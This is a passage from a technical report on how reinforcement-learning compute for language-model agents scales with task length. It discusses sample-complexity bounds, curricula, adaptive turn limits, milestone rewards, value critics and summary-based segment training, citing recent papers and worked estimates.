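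The question concerns "tabular" problems, which have so few situations, or states, that the learner can keep a record of each one. Suppose there are S states and A possible actions, and each attempt lasts H steps. The aim is to find a way of acting whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts must grow at least in proportion to:

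S × A × H / ε²

This assumes that the total reward for an attempt is at most 1, whatever its length. If each step could earn up to 1 point instead, a 1,000-step attempt could earn 1,000 points, and getting within 0.1 of the best total would be a much stricter goal than in a one-step attempt. Many earlier results also assumed that no single step could earn more than 1/H, where H is the number of steps, which rules out an outcome reward. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that removing this restriction from the older results adds extra factors of H. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) gives "spiky" rewards as a reason to prefer the looser condition, which limits only the total.

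In 2020 researchers refuted the conjecture, but their algorithm took exponential time to run. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then found an efficient one. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of attempts it needs is at most:

S × A / ε² + S² × A / ε

The horizon H appears only inside the logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, the conjecture would imply about 4,000 attempts for a one-step problem and 4 million for a 1,000-step problem. The new formula gives 8,000 at any horizon, before including the logarithms. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* describes a later bound that does not depend on H but grows exponentially with the number of states.

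These algorithms avoid the p^h problem because they learn from failed attempts too. The learner records where each action led in each state, gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and uses its records to plan. The environment's rules are the same at every step, so a long attempt visits the same few states repeatedly and yields more information about them. An update based only on an outcome reward uses little of this information.

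The theory doesn't extend to language-model agents. If each possible text counts as a state, there are about 10^481 states for texts of just 100 tokens, and the formula gives a useless number. A language model has to generalise from one situation to another, which these proofs don't cover. The rules may also change as a project moves from one stage to the next. Zhang and colleagues note that when the rules can differ at every step, an extra factor of √H in the learner's accumulated losses is unavoidable, so the number of attempts needed again grows in proportion to H.

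Even where the theory applies, longer attempts still use more tokens, because the theory covers only the number of attempts and each attempt still has H steps. If 8,000 attempts are enough at both 10 steps and 1,000 steps, the agent takes 100 times as many steps in total on the longer task. For the compute to stay level, the longer task would have to need only 80 attempts. No general guarantee of that is possible, because a long task may depend entirely on its first move, and learning that move takes as many attempts as learning a one-step task. Premise 3 therefore holds in the worst case. The number of attempts need not rise with the horizon, but it may not fall enough to keep the compute level.

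### From small experiments to large training runs

Developers would like to predict how much compute training on much longer tasks will take by fitting a curve to small experiments. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind, but they varied the amount of compute rather than the task length. They trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and used runs of up to 10^17 FLOP to choose the settings and predict the results of larger runs.

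The predictions were good. At a hundred times as much compute, the predicted win rates were about 11% off. Using the fitted curves to plan a run raised the best published score on Craftax from 20.6% to 54.0%, although the new agent saw 135 billion frames of the game and the earlier one saw 4 billion. The researchers had to rate agents by how often they outscored other agents, because curves fitted to the average game score extrapolated poorly.

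At smaller budgets, though, the results in Craftax were inconsistent. A larger model did better than a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. The researchers think this happened because what the agents were learning changed. Agents first learned to fight enemies, which was fairly easy, then stopped fighting when they discovered that entering a dungeon earned more reward. The new skill could reuse the part of the network that had handled fighting, so a larger network helped little, and the smaller model had the advantage of seeing more of the game for the same compute.

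For this reason, the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. They also note that Hilton and colleagues never tested their curves on larger runs. A coding agent might change similarly if it first learned to patch individual failures and later discovered that redesigning a module worked better. A curve fitted before that discovery could mispredict how much compute later training would need.

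## Starting with short tasks and lengthening them

If a model almost never completes a 200-step task, a developer can train it on 10-step tasks first. As the model becomes more reliable at each step, it starts to complete longer tasks often enough to learn from them, and the developer moves on to those. This is called a curriculum, and it is the standard way to address the p^h problem of compounding errors.

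### How one stage prepares the next

Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and a single mistake fails the task. Its developer wants it to handle 80-step tasks and runs 16 rollouts for each task.

1. At 80 steps, the model succeeds about once in 4,600 attempts. More than 99% of groups contain no success, so they leave the weights unchanged.
2. At 10 steps, it succeeds 35% of the time, and nearly every group contains both passes and failures. The developer trains here until each step is 97% reliable.
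3. At 40 steps, the improved model succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 1.5% before. The developer trains here until each step is 99% reliable.
4. At 80 steps, it now succeeds 45% of the time, so training at full length works.

Starting with short tasks and lengthening them lets the developer avoid running thousands of failed rollouts for each success. An 80-step rollout still takes as much compute at the end of training as it did at the beginning.

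All-fail groups are common even on fairly short tasks. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use software tools. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, all 16 attempts failed in 43% of groups at the start of training and in 23% at the end.

The example assumes that long tasks require the same skills as short ones, only for more steps. If they also require other skills, practice on short tasks will raise the success rate at the next length by less than calculated.

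### Chained school problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested a curriculum on tasks whose length they could set exactly. They chained word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, so that each answer supplied a number for the next question. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10. A girl is saving for a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and she needs another $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in each letter a man writes to two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model receives all three questions at once and gets a reward only if its last answer is 1,040.

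The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage had 200 updates, with one chain and 16 rollouts per update. For comparison, they used the same amount of compute to train the model only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of all five lengths. The table gives percentage accuracy on new chains.

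| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 |
| Chains of five only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Random mixture | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.91 | 56.22 | 37.76 | 15.55 | 8.63 |
| Curriculum up to five | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 |

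Only the curriculum improved accuracy on chains of three or more, nearly doubling it at length 3 and almost tripling it at length 5. The final model still failed nine times out of ten on the longest chains.

Training on shorter chains also prepared the model for longer ones. Training up to length 4 raised accuracy at length 5 from 3.57% to 9.23%, before the model had practised on any chains of five. If every chain of five were equally hard, the share of groups with at least one success would have risen from 44% to 79%.

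The random mixture did surprisingly badly. Accuracy at length 2 fell by 22 percentage points, even though the mixture contained plenty of short chains. According to Motwani and colleagues' analysis, a model trained on a mixture should learn the same things as one trained on a curriculum, only more slowly. Something else probably went wrong in that run, so the table may exaggerate the advantage of training on the lengths in order.

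The experiment was also very small. Even if every rollout had reached its token limit, which rose from 768 to 1,536, all five stages together would have taken about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, excluding the prompts. The gain was smaller in a second test, which used a model with 7 billion weights and harder mathematics problems. Average accuracy on chains of one to four problems rose from 45.5% to 50.7%, compared with 47.8% after ordinary training on single problems.

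### Skills that appear only in longer tasks

Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved about 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three, but it managed only 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain requires something extra, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They write the chance of still being right after problem j as:

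s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

Here p is the model's reliability on a single problem, and σ_j is its reliability at any extra skill needed at position j in the chain. Training on single problems can raise p but not σ_j, which would explain why it helped so little on longer chains.

The table gives rough values for σ. Dividing the accuracy at length 2 by the accuracy at length 1, and then by p, gives a σ₂ of 0.51 before training and 0.79 after the full curriculum. By the same method, σ₄ rose from 0.40 to 0.60, while σ₃ and σ₅ hardly changed. So most of the improvement at length 5 came from handling the second and fourth problems better. These estimates are noisy because very few of the longest chains were solved.

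Part of the gap may also arise because the later problems are harder in themselves. Inserting one answer into the next question changes the numbers in it, which may make some of the arithmetic more awkward than in the original problems. That part of the gap would not be evidence that the model needs a separate skill for long chains.

### A proof that curricula avoid exponential cost

Motwani and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a curriculum avoids an exponential number of attempts. The proof compares the useful part of an update with its noise. When the final reward is the only score and success is rare, this signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to:

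number of rollouts × chance of success

If each of 20 steps succeeds 60% of the time, the whole task succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, so an update needs roughly that many rollouts. Each additional step multiplies the number by about 1.7.

In a curriculum, the model masters the early steps before training adds a new one, so most attempts reach the new step and their results depend mainly on it. The hardest part of each stage comes near its end, when the model rarely gets the new step wrong and the developer needs many rollouts to see enough failures. To succeed on half of all 20-step tasks, the model must get each step right about 96.6% of the time. At that rate, it fails the new step about once in 29 attempts, so each update needs only on the order of 29 rollouts. The number of rollouts needed per update grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

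The proof relies on several assumptions:

- One wrong step fails the task, and each new step starts with a moderate chance of success.
- The extra skill for each position has its own separate set of weights, so practising shorter tasks cannot improve it.
- The model masters each length before moving on and does not forget earlier skills.
- The useful part of the update does not shrink too quickly as the model approaches mastery.

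Real models share weights between skills, which could make later steps easier to learn or cause the model to forget earlier ones. The experiment didn't satisfy the mastery condition either. A 50% success rate at length 5 requires each link to be about 87% reliable, but the model got the second link right only about 65% of the time when it moved on from chains of two. The experiment shows that a curriculum can help even without mastery, but it doesn't test the proof's prediction about training compute.

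The exponential advantage also applies only in comparison with training at full length from the beginning. For tasks of up to H steps, the same analysis estimates that training on a uniform mixture of lengths takes about H times as long as a curriculum.

The proof also counts rollouts rather than tokens. With H stages, a batch size proportional to H and rollouts that lengthen by one step at each stage, the total number of tokens grows roughly as H³ if every stage takes the same number of updates. Doubling the horizon would then multiply the compute by about eight. This is far slower than exponential growth, but it gives no reason to expect the compute to stay level. The proof therefore doesn't undermine premise 3, that the number of attempts doesn't fall enough to compensate for their length.

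### Trading compute for long examples

Long training tasks may be scarcer than short ones, so Motwani and colleagues tested whether a curriculum could work with fewer of them. They kept the total at 400 chains, varied the proportions of short and long chains, and trained at each length until accuracy stopped improving.

| Chains of 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 problems | Training tokens | Accuracy at length 4 |
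|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 415,940 | 16.6% |
| 150 / 115 / 85 / 50 | 532,610 | 15.0% |
| 175 / 100 / 75 / 50 | 515,110 | 16.1% |
| 200 / 125 / 50 / 25 | 550,730 | 15.5% |

With a quarter as many of the longest chains, the model did almost as well but needed 32% more tokens. A smaller model trained to multiply numbers showed a similar trade-off.

This is useful to a developer who has too few long tasks but compute to spare. For a developer with a compute cap and unlimited free environments, the evenly divided set was the best choice in the table.

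### Limiting the attempt instead of the task

Chaining works because researchers can construct a task of any length. Doing a research project or fixing a software bug has no obvious shorter version, so other researchers leave the task unchanged and limit how long the agent may spend on it, raising the limit as training goes on.

Lowering the turn limit is a different kind of curriculum because it can't make a given task easier, and it may turn a slow success into a failure. It mainly reduces the compute used on failures, since an agent that is no longer making progress can't continue for another fifty turns. In the early stages, an agent trained with an outcome reward learns only about tasks it can finish quickly.

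*KLong* describes the longest example. The researchers trained a model with 106 billion weights to reproduce the main results of machine-learning papers, which can take an agent more than 12 hours. They first trained it to imitate thousands of long rollouts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These were too long for the model's context, so they cut them into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the task description and the agent's reading of the paper, so the model always had the essential background.

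Reinforcement learning followed, with time limits of two, four and six hours. When time ran out, the system stopped the agent and another model graded the unfinished code against a detailed rubric. The agent could learn from unfinished attempts because they earned partial credit. This is an exception to Premise 1, that a useful training signal needs a finished attempt.

| Stage | Average score on 20 papers |
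|---|---|
| Before imitating long rollouts | 38.63 |
| After imitating long rollouts | 55.92 |
| After training with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| After training with a 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| After training with a 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Imitation provided 17 of the 24 points gained. It also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733, and from about 1.5 hours to almost nine. So the model learned to work for that long mainly by copying a stronger model, whose own training had already used a great deal of compute. Under Aguirre's method, that compute would also count towards the cap.

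The three reinforcement learning stages are hard to interpret separately because scores on individual papers changed a lot between them. One score fell from 42.6 to 1.3 after the first stage, then recovered to 35.8 after the second. No run used a six-hour limit from the start, so the gain from raising the limit gradually is unknown. The final limit was half the 12 hours the agent gets in the test.

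The time limits also don't show how the compute was divided. Agents took many turns early on, while they read the paper and wrote code, and fewer later, while they waited for experiments to run, so a six-hour rollout probably used less than three times the tokens of a two-hour one.

### Do rising limits save compute?

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and rising limits on the number of turns. When they trained an agent to answer questions by searching, a fixed limit of ten turns produced quick progress and then a collapse. With five turns, training was stable but levelled off early. A limit that rose in stages gave the best final result. For their 7-billion-weight model, rising limits improved the overall score from 34% to 38% on search, from 22% to 26% on web navigation, and from 89% to 91% in a crafting game. They say the method dramatically reduces the compute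 needed, but give no figure alongside the claim.

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, saw a similar pattern with longer rollouts. They trained a research agent that reads web pages and images, raising its limit from 25 tool-using turns to 75, in a context of 128,000 tokens. A run that allowed 75 turns from the beginning did no better at first than one that allowed 25, and then got worse. The longer limit may not have caused the decline, though, because that run also kept learning from a teacher model, which Tai and colleagues recommend stopping after a short warm-up.

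Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements of compute in *Elastic Horizon*. They first trained agents with fixed limits of 10 to 80 turns on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping. Performance rose steeply up to a limit of about 30 turns and then levelled off, while the compute used for each update kept growing.

The method looks for that point automatically. It records how many turns recent successful attempts took, finds the number that covers 90% of them, and adds ten to set a target. For example, if 90% of successes took 24 turns or fewer, the target is 34. After each update, the limit moves a tenth of the way towards the target, so it can fall as well as rise.

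| Method (7-billion-weight model) | Tokens to reach 50% success | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 50 turns | 50.2 million | 56.5% |
| Limit rises steadily from 10 to 50 | 74.0 million | 50.4% |
| Limit rises in steps from 15 to 50 | Never reached | 49.5% |
| Limit follows recent successes | 36.3 million | 56.9% |

(Zhang and colleagues label these rates as averages over eight attempts. But elsewhere they give the adaptive method an average of 39.5%, and 56.9% as its score for the best of eight attempts, so the measure is unclear.)

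The adaptive limit saved 28% of the tokens, but the steadily rising one used 47% more than no curriculum. Under the rising limit, shorter rollouts reduced the tokens used per update, but the agent needed so many more updates that the total went up. The adaptive limit's advantage also shrank later in training. By the time each method reached its best score, the adaptive limit had used only 6% fewer tokens than the fixed one.

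Even the 28% may depend on careful tuning. The average success rate on AppWorld fell from 39% with ten extra turns to 12% with five, 26% with 15 and 33% with 20. Nothing about the method explains this uneven pattern, so a developer with new tasks might have to run several trials to find a good setting, which would also use compute.

A 28% saving is useful but small compared with the growth in rollout length. If tasks become ten times as long and the number of attempts stays the same, training still takes more than seven times as much compute, even with that saving.

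### The price of the longest stage

A curriculum that ends at full length has to run full-length rollouts in its last stage. That stage's share of the total compute depends on how quickly the number of rollouts falls as they get longer.

This example uses the same hypothetical model with 10^11 active weights and leaves out the compute for attention. The developer starts with 800,000 rollouts of 62,500 tokens each and doubles the length four times, ending at one million tokens. The table shows each stage's share of the total compute if the number of rollouts stays the same, halves, or falls to a quarter with each doubling.

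| Tokens per rollout | Same number | Number halves | Number falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,500 | 3% | 20% | 52% |
| 125,000 | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| 250,000 | 13% | 20% | 13% |
| 500,000 | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 million | 52% | 20% | 3% |
| Total FLOP | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 7.8 × 10^22 |

If every stage has the same number of rollouts, the last stage takes just over half of the compute. Running all four million rollouts at full length would take 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the curriculum cuts compute by a factor of about 2.6. The true saving is larger if training at full length from the start would have failed. A sixth stage, at two million tokens, would take slightly more compute than the first five together, so each doubling of the rollout length still roughly doubles the total.

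If the number of rollouts halves each time rollout length doubles, every doubling adds the same 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the last stage needs only 50,000 rollouts. If the number falls to a quarter each time, the last stage needs about 3,000 rollouts, and the total never reaches 8 × 10^22 FLOP however many stages the developer adds. In that case, rollout length would hardly affect whether training stays under a compute cap.

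Published curricula mostly resemble the equal-numbers case. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about long documents in three stages, with limits of roughly 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens and one pass through the data at each. If each pass had the same number of examples and all of them reached the limit, the last stage would take 57% of the tokens. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) excluded long examples during only the first 20% of updates.

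These choices don't establish how many long rollouts a model needs, because the researchers weren't trying to minimise them. When Motwani and colleagues trained at each length until accuracy stopped improving, with the same number of chains at each, the number of updates rose from 100 for single problems to 150 for chains of four, which is worse than the equal-numbers case. In their main experiment, however, they could have skipped the final stage, with chains of five, and lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy at that length. That stage may have used up to a quarter of all the tokens.

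A developer can also shorten the part of the task that the model practises. Kim and colleagues started agents near the end of a task that an earlier rollout had completed, which reduced GPU time by about 8% on one benchmark and 21% on another.

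## Splitting long tasks into parts

Starting an agent near the end of a task lets it practise one part without using the compute needed to run the whole task. A developer can also score each part separately.

A job of one million tokens might consist of 20 parts of 50,000 tokens each. Suppose the agent gets each part right 70% of the time, and one bad part ruins the result. If every attempt runs to the end, the agent succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, or once per 1.25 billion tokens. If a check after each part catches every failure and the agent can retry that part from a saved copy, it needs 1.4 tries per part on average and finishes after about 1.4 million tokens, almost 900 times fewer.

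A check like that would undermine Premise 1, that a useful training signal needs a finished attempt. Perfect checks are rare, so researchers have looked for other ways to get some of the saving. Some methods use fewer decisions, others give rewards sooner, and a few train the model on fewer tokens.

### Fewer decisions

A macro action bundles several actions into one decision. A coding agent might write one script that installs, builds and tests a program, instead of issuing three commands and reading the output of each.

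In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether length alone makes training harder. Their tasks had identical rules and required the same kind of reasoning, differing only in the number of actions needed for success. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. They worked mainly with a model of 1.7 billion weights, according to *horizon length*, labindex's short note on the research.

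Longer tasks alone made training unstable, and performance eventually collapsed. WisPaper's summary, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), reports that the collapse came on puzzles with about 20 to 30 empty cells, while training on shorter puzzles went better. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding a successful sequence and to noise in credit assignment.

Two changes made training stable again: letting the agent fill several cells per turn, and rewarding subgoals such as completing one 3×3 block. The same changes helped in the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and in web navigation, according to the plain-language summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. When the researchers lengthened the horizon again during training, performance eventually collapsed, according to labindex. This is good evidence that the length itself caused the instability.

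Why macro actions help is less obvious, because their effect on the success rate depends on what causes the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent has to fill 30 Sudoku cells, one per turn, and gets each one right 95% of the time, so it solves 21% of puzzles. If it instead fills three cells per turn and its mistakes are errors in Sudoku reasoning, each turn succeeds 86% of the time, and it still solves 21% of puzzles in ten turns. If its mistakes come from taking a turn, such as badly formatting a command or misreading the board, each turn still succeeds 95% of the time, and it solves 60% of puzzles.

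Macro actions can help even in the first case, because the credit is divided among fewer decisions. By the coin-tossing estimate, going from 30 decisions to 10 cuts the number of rollouts needed by about two thirds. The rollouts also get shorter if the agent reads the board 10 times instead of 30.

A bundle of actions can be too large. *When to Re-Commit* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that replanning after every action takes a lot of compute, but errors build up when an agent carries out many actions without checking the results. Most systems fix the number of actions per bundle in advance. According to WisPaper, letting the model choose the number worked better in Kim and colleagues' tests.

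Developers may not have to design the bundles of steps themselves. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that learned shortcuts for combining several rewriting steps into one. The model kept finding new shortcuts throughout training, and by the end most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

Kim and colleagues' agents also handled longer tasks than any they had trained on, an ability called horizon generalization. WisPaper gives the example of a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells that could also solve puzzles with 45. This is possible because high accuracy on each cell still gives a good chance of solving a longer puzzle, even though errors compound. A model that is 99% reliable on each cell solves 74% of 30-cell puzzles and, without learning anything extra, 64% of 45-cell ones. The skill did not extend to puzzles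 that needed an unfamiliar solving technique.

Developers also cannot count on reliability staying the same as tasks get longer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model that had learned four-step tasks perfectly by imitation completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step ones. On steps five to eight of the eight-step tasks, it chose the right action 69% of the time, even when all the earlier steps were correct. At that rate, it would get all four steps right 22% of the time, which is close to the observed 25%. So the model failed mainly because it was bad at the later steps, not because small errors accumulated.

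### Rewards before the end

A subgoal reward shortens the gap between an action and its score without shortening the rollout. The simplest kind is based on milestones, which are changes in the environment that software can detect.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. If an agent is supposed to heat an apple and put it on a shelf, but heats it and puts it in the wrong place, it gets an outcome reward of zero, the same as if it had never left the first room. In ordinary training, between 39% and 47% of rollouts reached at least one milestone but failed the task.

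Their method, called BEACON, cuts each rollout at its milestones. An action that comes k steps before a completed milestone earns:

milestone reward × 0.95^k

An action ten steps before the agent picks up the apple earns about 60% of the reward. The algorithm compares each segment only with the same segment in other rollouts that reached that milestone, so a later mistake doesn't count against the earlier work. It adds the advantage from this comparison to the usual advantage from the final result.

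The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion weights, along with the relative gain for a larger model.

| Actions in the shortest solution | GRPO | BEACON | Relative gain | Relative gain, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 76.7% | 96.8% | 26.2% | 13.1% |
| 5 to 7 | 73.9% | 87.0% | 17.7% | 19.1% |
| 8 or more | 53.5% | 92.9% | 73.6% | 39.1% |

Wang and colleagues describe the gains as growing with the horizon, from 26.2% to 73.6%. However, the smaller model's gain dips at intermediate horizons, while the larger model's rises steadily but by less. They count tasks of eight or more actions as "long", though eight actions is a very short job for a coding agent.

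The share of rollouts the model learned from rose from 23.7% to 82.0%, which is the more useful figure for estimating compute. If a developer therefore needed 3.5 times fewer rollouts, each one could be 3.5 times as long for the same total compute. A developer can make this saving only once, as with the gains from better environments.

Other results also suggest that milestones help most on long tasks with distinct stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) reports a gain of 11.5 points in ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out simulated experiments over 30 turns. It reports little gain on short question-answering tasks, which have few intermediate stages to score.

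Splitting a task into too many subtasks can lower the success rate. In *StructRL* (2026), a language model split robot tasks into smaller and smaller subtasks. Success was highest at an average of five subtasks and 10 to 17 points lower at 52, depending on the length of the task. For this test, the researchers dropped their usual rule that every subtask must be verifiable and represent progress, so many of the 52 may have rewarded steps that didn't advance the task.

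In the extreme case, every step earns a score. Motwani and colleagues prove that in their simplified model this is equivalent to a curriculum, so step-level rewards can also avoid the exponential number of attempts. But they require a way to score each step. A simulator can detect when an apple is hot, but few programs can determine whether the third paragraph of a bug report pointed the investigation in the right direction.

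### Estimating the rest of the task

A developer without milestones can train a critic to estimate the chance of eventual success from any point. If V is that estimate, the credit for an action is how much it changes:

credit = V after the action − V before it

Suppose an agent has an estimated 30% chance of fixing a bug. Reproducing the crash raises the estimate to 55%, a wrong edit lowers it to 50%, and a correct edit then makes all the tests pass, for a final reward of 1. Each action earns the change it causes, so the three earn +0.25, −0.05 and +0.50. The total is 0.70, the final reward minus the starting estimate. A poor estimate in the middle can therefore give an action too much or too little credit, but it can't change the total.

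The main difficulty is estimating V accurately, as PPO's failure on the longest Sudoku puzzles showed. One remedy is to measure V directly by running the agent many times from the same point, but Wang and colleagues note that this multiplies the compute.

*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a compromise that uses less compute. The system restores two saved points from a rollout, runs four short continuations from each, and uses the results to correct a small value estimator. Compared with a strong existing method, it raised the success rate by 2.2 points in ALFWorld, 2.4 on the shopping site WebShop and 4.2 in ScienceWorld.

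Adding the estimates took 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment but only 1.25 times as much clock time, because the model does not train on the continuations. When Ma and colleagues gave the existing method the same number of GPU-hours, it was still 1.6 points behind on ALFWorld and 1.8 behind on WebShop. The estimates were therefore worth the extra compute, though the gain is modest.

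These rollouts still ran to the end. In principle, V could also replace the rest of the task, as Taylor suggested. A developer who stopped a million-token rollout after 200,000 tokens and used V as the score would save 80% of the compute, but would not learn whether V was accurate.

Saved points are also useful as starting points. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. It succeeds 1.8% of the time when it starts from the beginning and 13% of the time when it starts from an error-free halfway point. If a full rollout takes one million tokens and 16 attempts share the same first half, each success takes about 4 million tokens on average, compared with 57 million from the beginning. However, the first half has to come from an earlier attempt, and the agent gets no practice at it.

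An agent can even choose when to go back to an earlier state. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent placed the first box, then spent six turns moving around without touching the second. It asked to return to the point just after it had placed the first box, and finished the puzzle in two more turns.

That works because the program can restore the board exactly. Cursor's snapshots restore a virtual machine in the same way, but they can't undo effects outside it, such as an email sent to a customer.

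### Training on bounded segments

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by never training its model on a full-length attempt. The model works on a problem for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and then starts a new segment with only the problem and the summary. It repeats this as often as the budget allows.

During training, the model first runs three segments in a row to produce summaries. The system picks two of the summaries, and the model makes eight attempts from each. Every attempt is one segment long and gets its own outcome reward, and training updates the weights using only these 16 attempts.

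To see what this saves, compare it with ordinary training on eight full-length rollouts per problem. Let c be the number of tokens in a segment and m the number of segments in a full attempt. If attention accounts for most of the compute, the compute for each sequence grows with the square of its length:

Ordinary training: 8 × (m × c)² = 8m²c²

Reasoning Cache: (3 + 2 × 8) × c² = 19c²

The second line doesn't contain m, so the training compute per problem stays the same however long the model works at test time. The ratio is 8m²/19. It is 8m/19 if compute grows only in proportion to length, either because the weights account for most of it or because ordinary rollouts also use summaries.

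| Full length | Segments (m) | Saving if attention dominates | Saving if compute is proportional to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 1 | None (2.4 times the compute) | None (2.4 times the compute) |
| 192,000 tokens | 12 | 61-fold | 5-fold |
| 512,000 tokens | 32 | 431-fold | 13-fold |

The last column is the fairer comparison for a large developer, since Cursor and others already use summaries to avoid the squared term. Both columns are based on the assumption that ordinary training would need the same number of updates to reach the same skill. Wu and colleagues couldn't test this, because 32,000 tokens was the longest rollout they could reliably use.

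If the model trained on only the first three segments of each problem, it would get no practice at the late stages of a long attempt. The system therefore stores the summaries and, on the second pass through the problems, starts from a stored summary instead of from the beginning. Each further pass goes up to three segments deeper. At a test length of 192,000 tokens, a second stage of training added 9.4 points on the AIME mathematics competition with stored summaries and about 4 points without them.

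The model had 4 billion weights and was trained only on mathematics. Accuracy is in per cent. In the last three rows, the model could use up to 12 segments for HMMT, a student mathematics competition, and up to 16 for the other two tests.

| | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one segment | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, with summaries | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
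| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with summaries | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Reasoning Cache training, with summaries | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

The trained model reached nearly 70% on HMMT with attempts of 512,000 tokens, 32 times as long as any it had trained on. For problems like these, Premise 2, that longer tasks need longer attempts, does not hold during training.

However, much of the gain came without training. On HMMT, summaries alone accounted for 17 of the 26.5 points gained, and on the science questions ordinary reinforcement learning did almost as well as the new method. If a developer relies on long chains of segments, they also add compute each time somebody uses the model.

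The method suits mathematics because the model can give a complete answer at the end of every segment for the grader to mark. When Wu and colleagues cut the untrained model's segments to 4,000 tokens, almost half ended before the model reached an answer, and accuracy fell substantially. A software project has no equivalent of a full answer after the first 16,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues also expect the method to do badly on problems that require a long search, because a summary can't list everything the model has already ruled out.

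### Imitating a slow solution

One of Cotra's reasons for shorter horizons was that long decisions can be built from short steps of reasoning. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber named in 2017, a model first solves a problem slowly, with many small steps and checks. It then trains to produce the result directly, and the process repeats with the improved model.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by training a network to predict the winner and to choose the moves that a search would find. The network could pick a move immediately, but the search, which used the network to examine hundreds of continuations, usually found a better one. Because the network could estimate who was ahead, the search did not have to play each line to the end. Learning to make these estimates still took tens of millions of complete games.

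An agent doing the 20-part job by the slow route would use 1.4 million tokens if the checks were perfect, or about 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP for a model with 10^11 active weights. Training the model to imitate the finished million-token solution would take another 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The total is close to the 8 × 10^17 FLOP of a single ordinary rollout, but the slow route would produce a success every time instead of once in 1,250 attempts.

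Golubev and colleagues' preliminary round of imitation was a single step of this kind. Chess is a much easier case than software because a chess program can simulate every move exactly and the rules determine who has won.

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the work between planning and execution. The model writes several plans and makes a full attempt at each, which determines the plan's score. Training then updates the weights using only the plan tokens. In the next phase, the best plan stays fixed while the model practises executing it. Jin and colleagues report 83.4% success on WebShop, compared with 67.4% for the best competing method.

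In the planning phase, the compute for a long rollout falls from about 8NT to little more than 2NT, because the model trains on only a small part of the rollout. But the model still has to generate all of it, so the compute for each plan grows with the length of the task.

### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Some decisions can't be scored reliably until the work is nearly finished. Suppose an agent building a booking system decides on the first morning to store every appointment in local time. For three days, each component passes its tests. On the fourth day, the agent adds customers in other countries and has to rewrite most of the program. By then, milestone rewards would have reinforced the original choice several times.

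BEACON explicitly assumes that the rest of a task depends on whether the agent reached a milestone, and hardly at all on how. This is reasonable for a task like heating an apple, since an agent holding the apple can heat it no matter where it found it. The assumption is often false for code, because a neat solution and a tangled one can pass the same tests, but the tangled one can make later work much harder.

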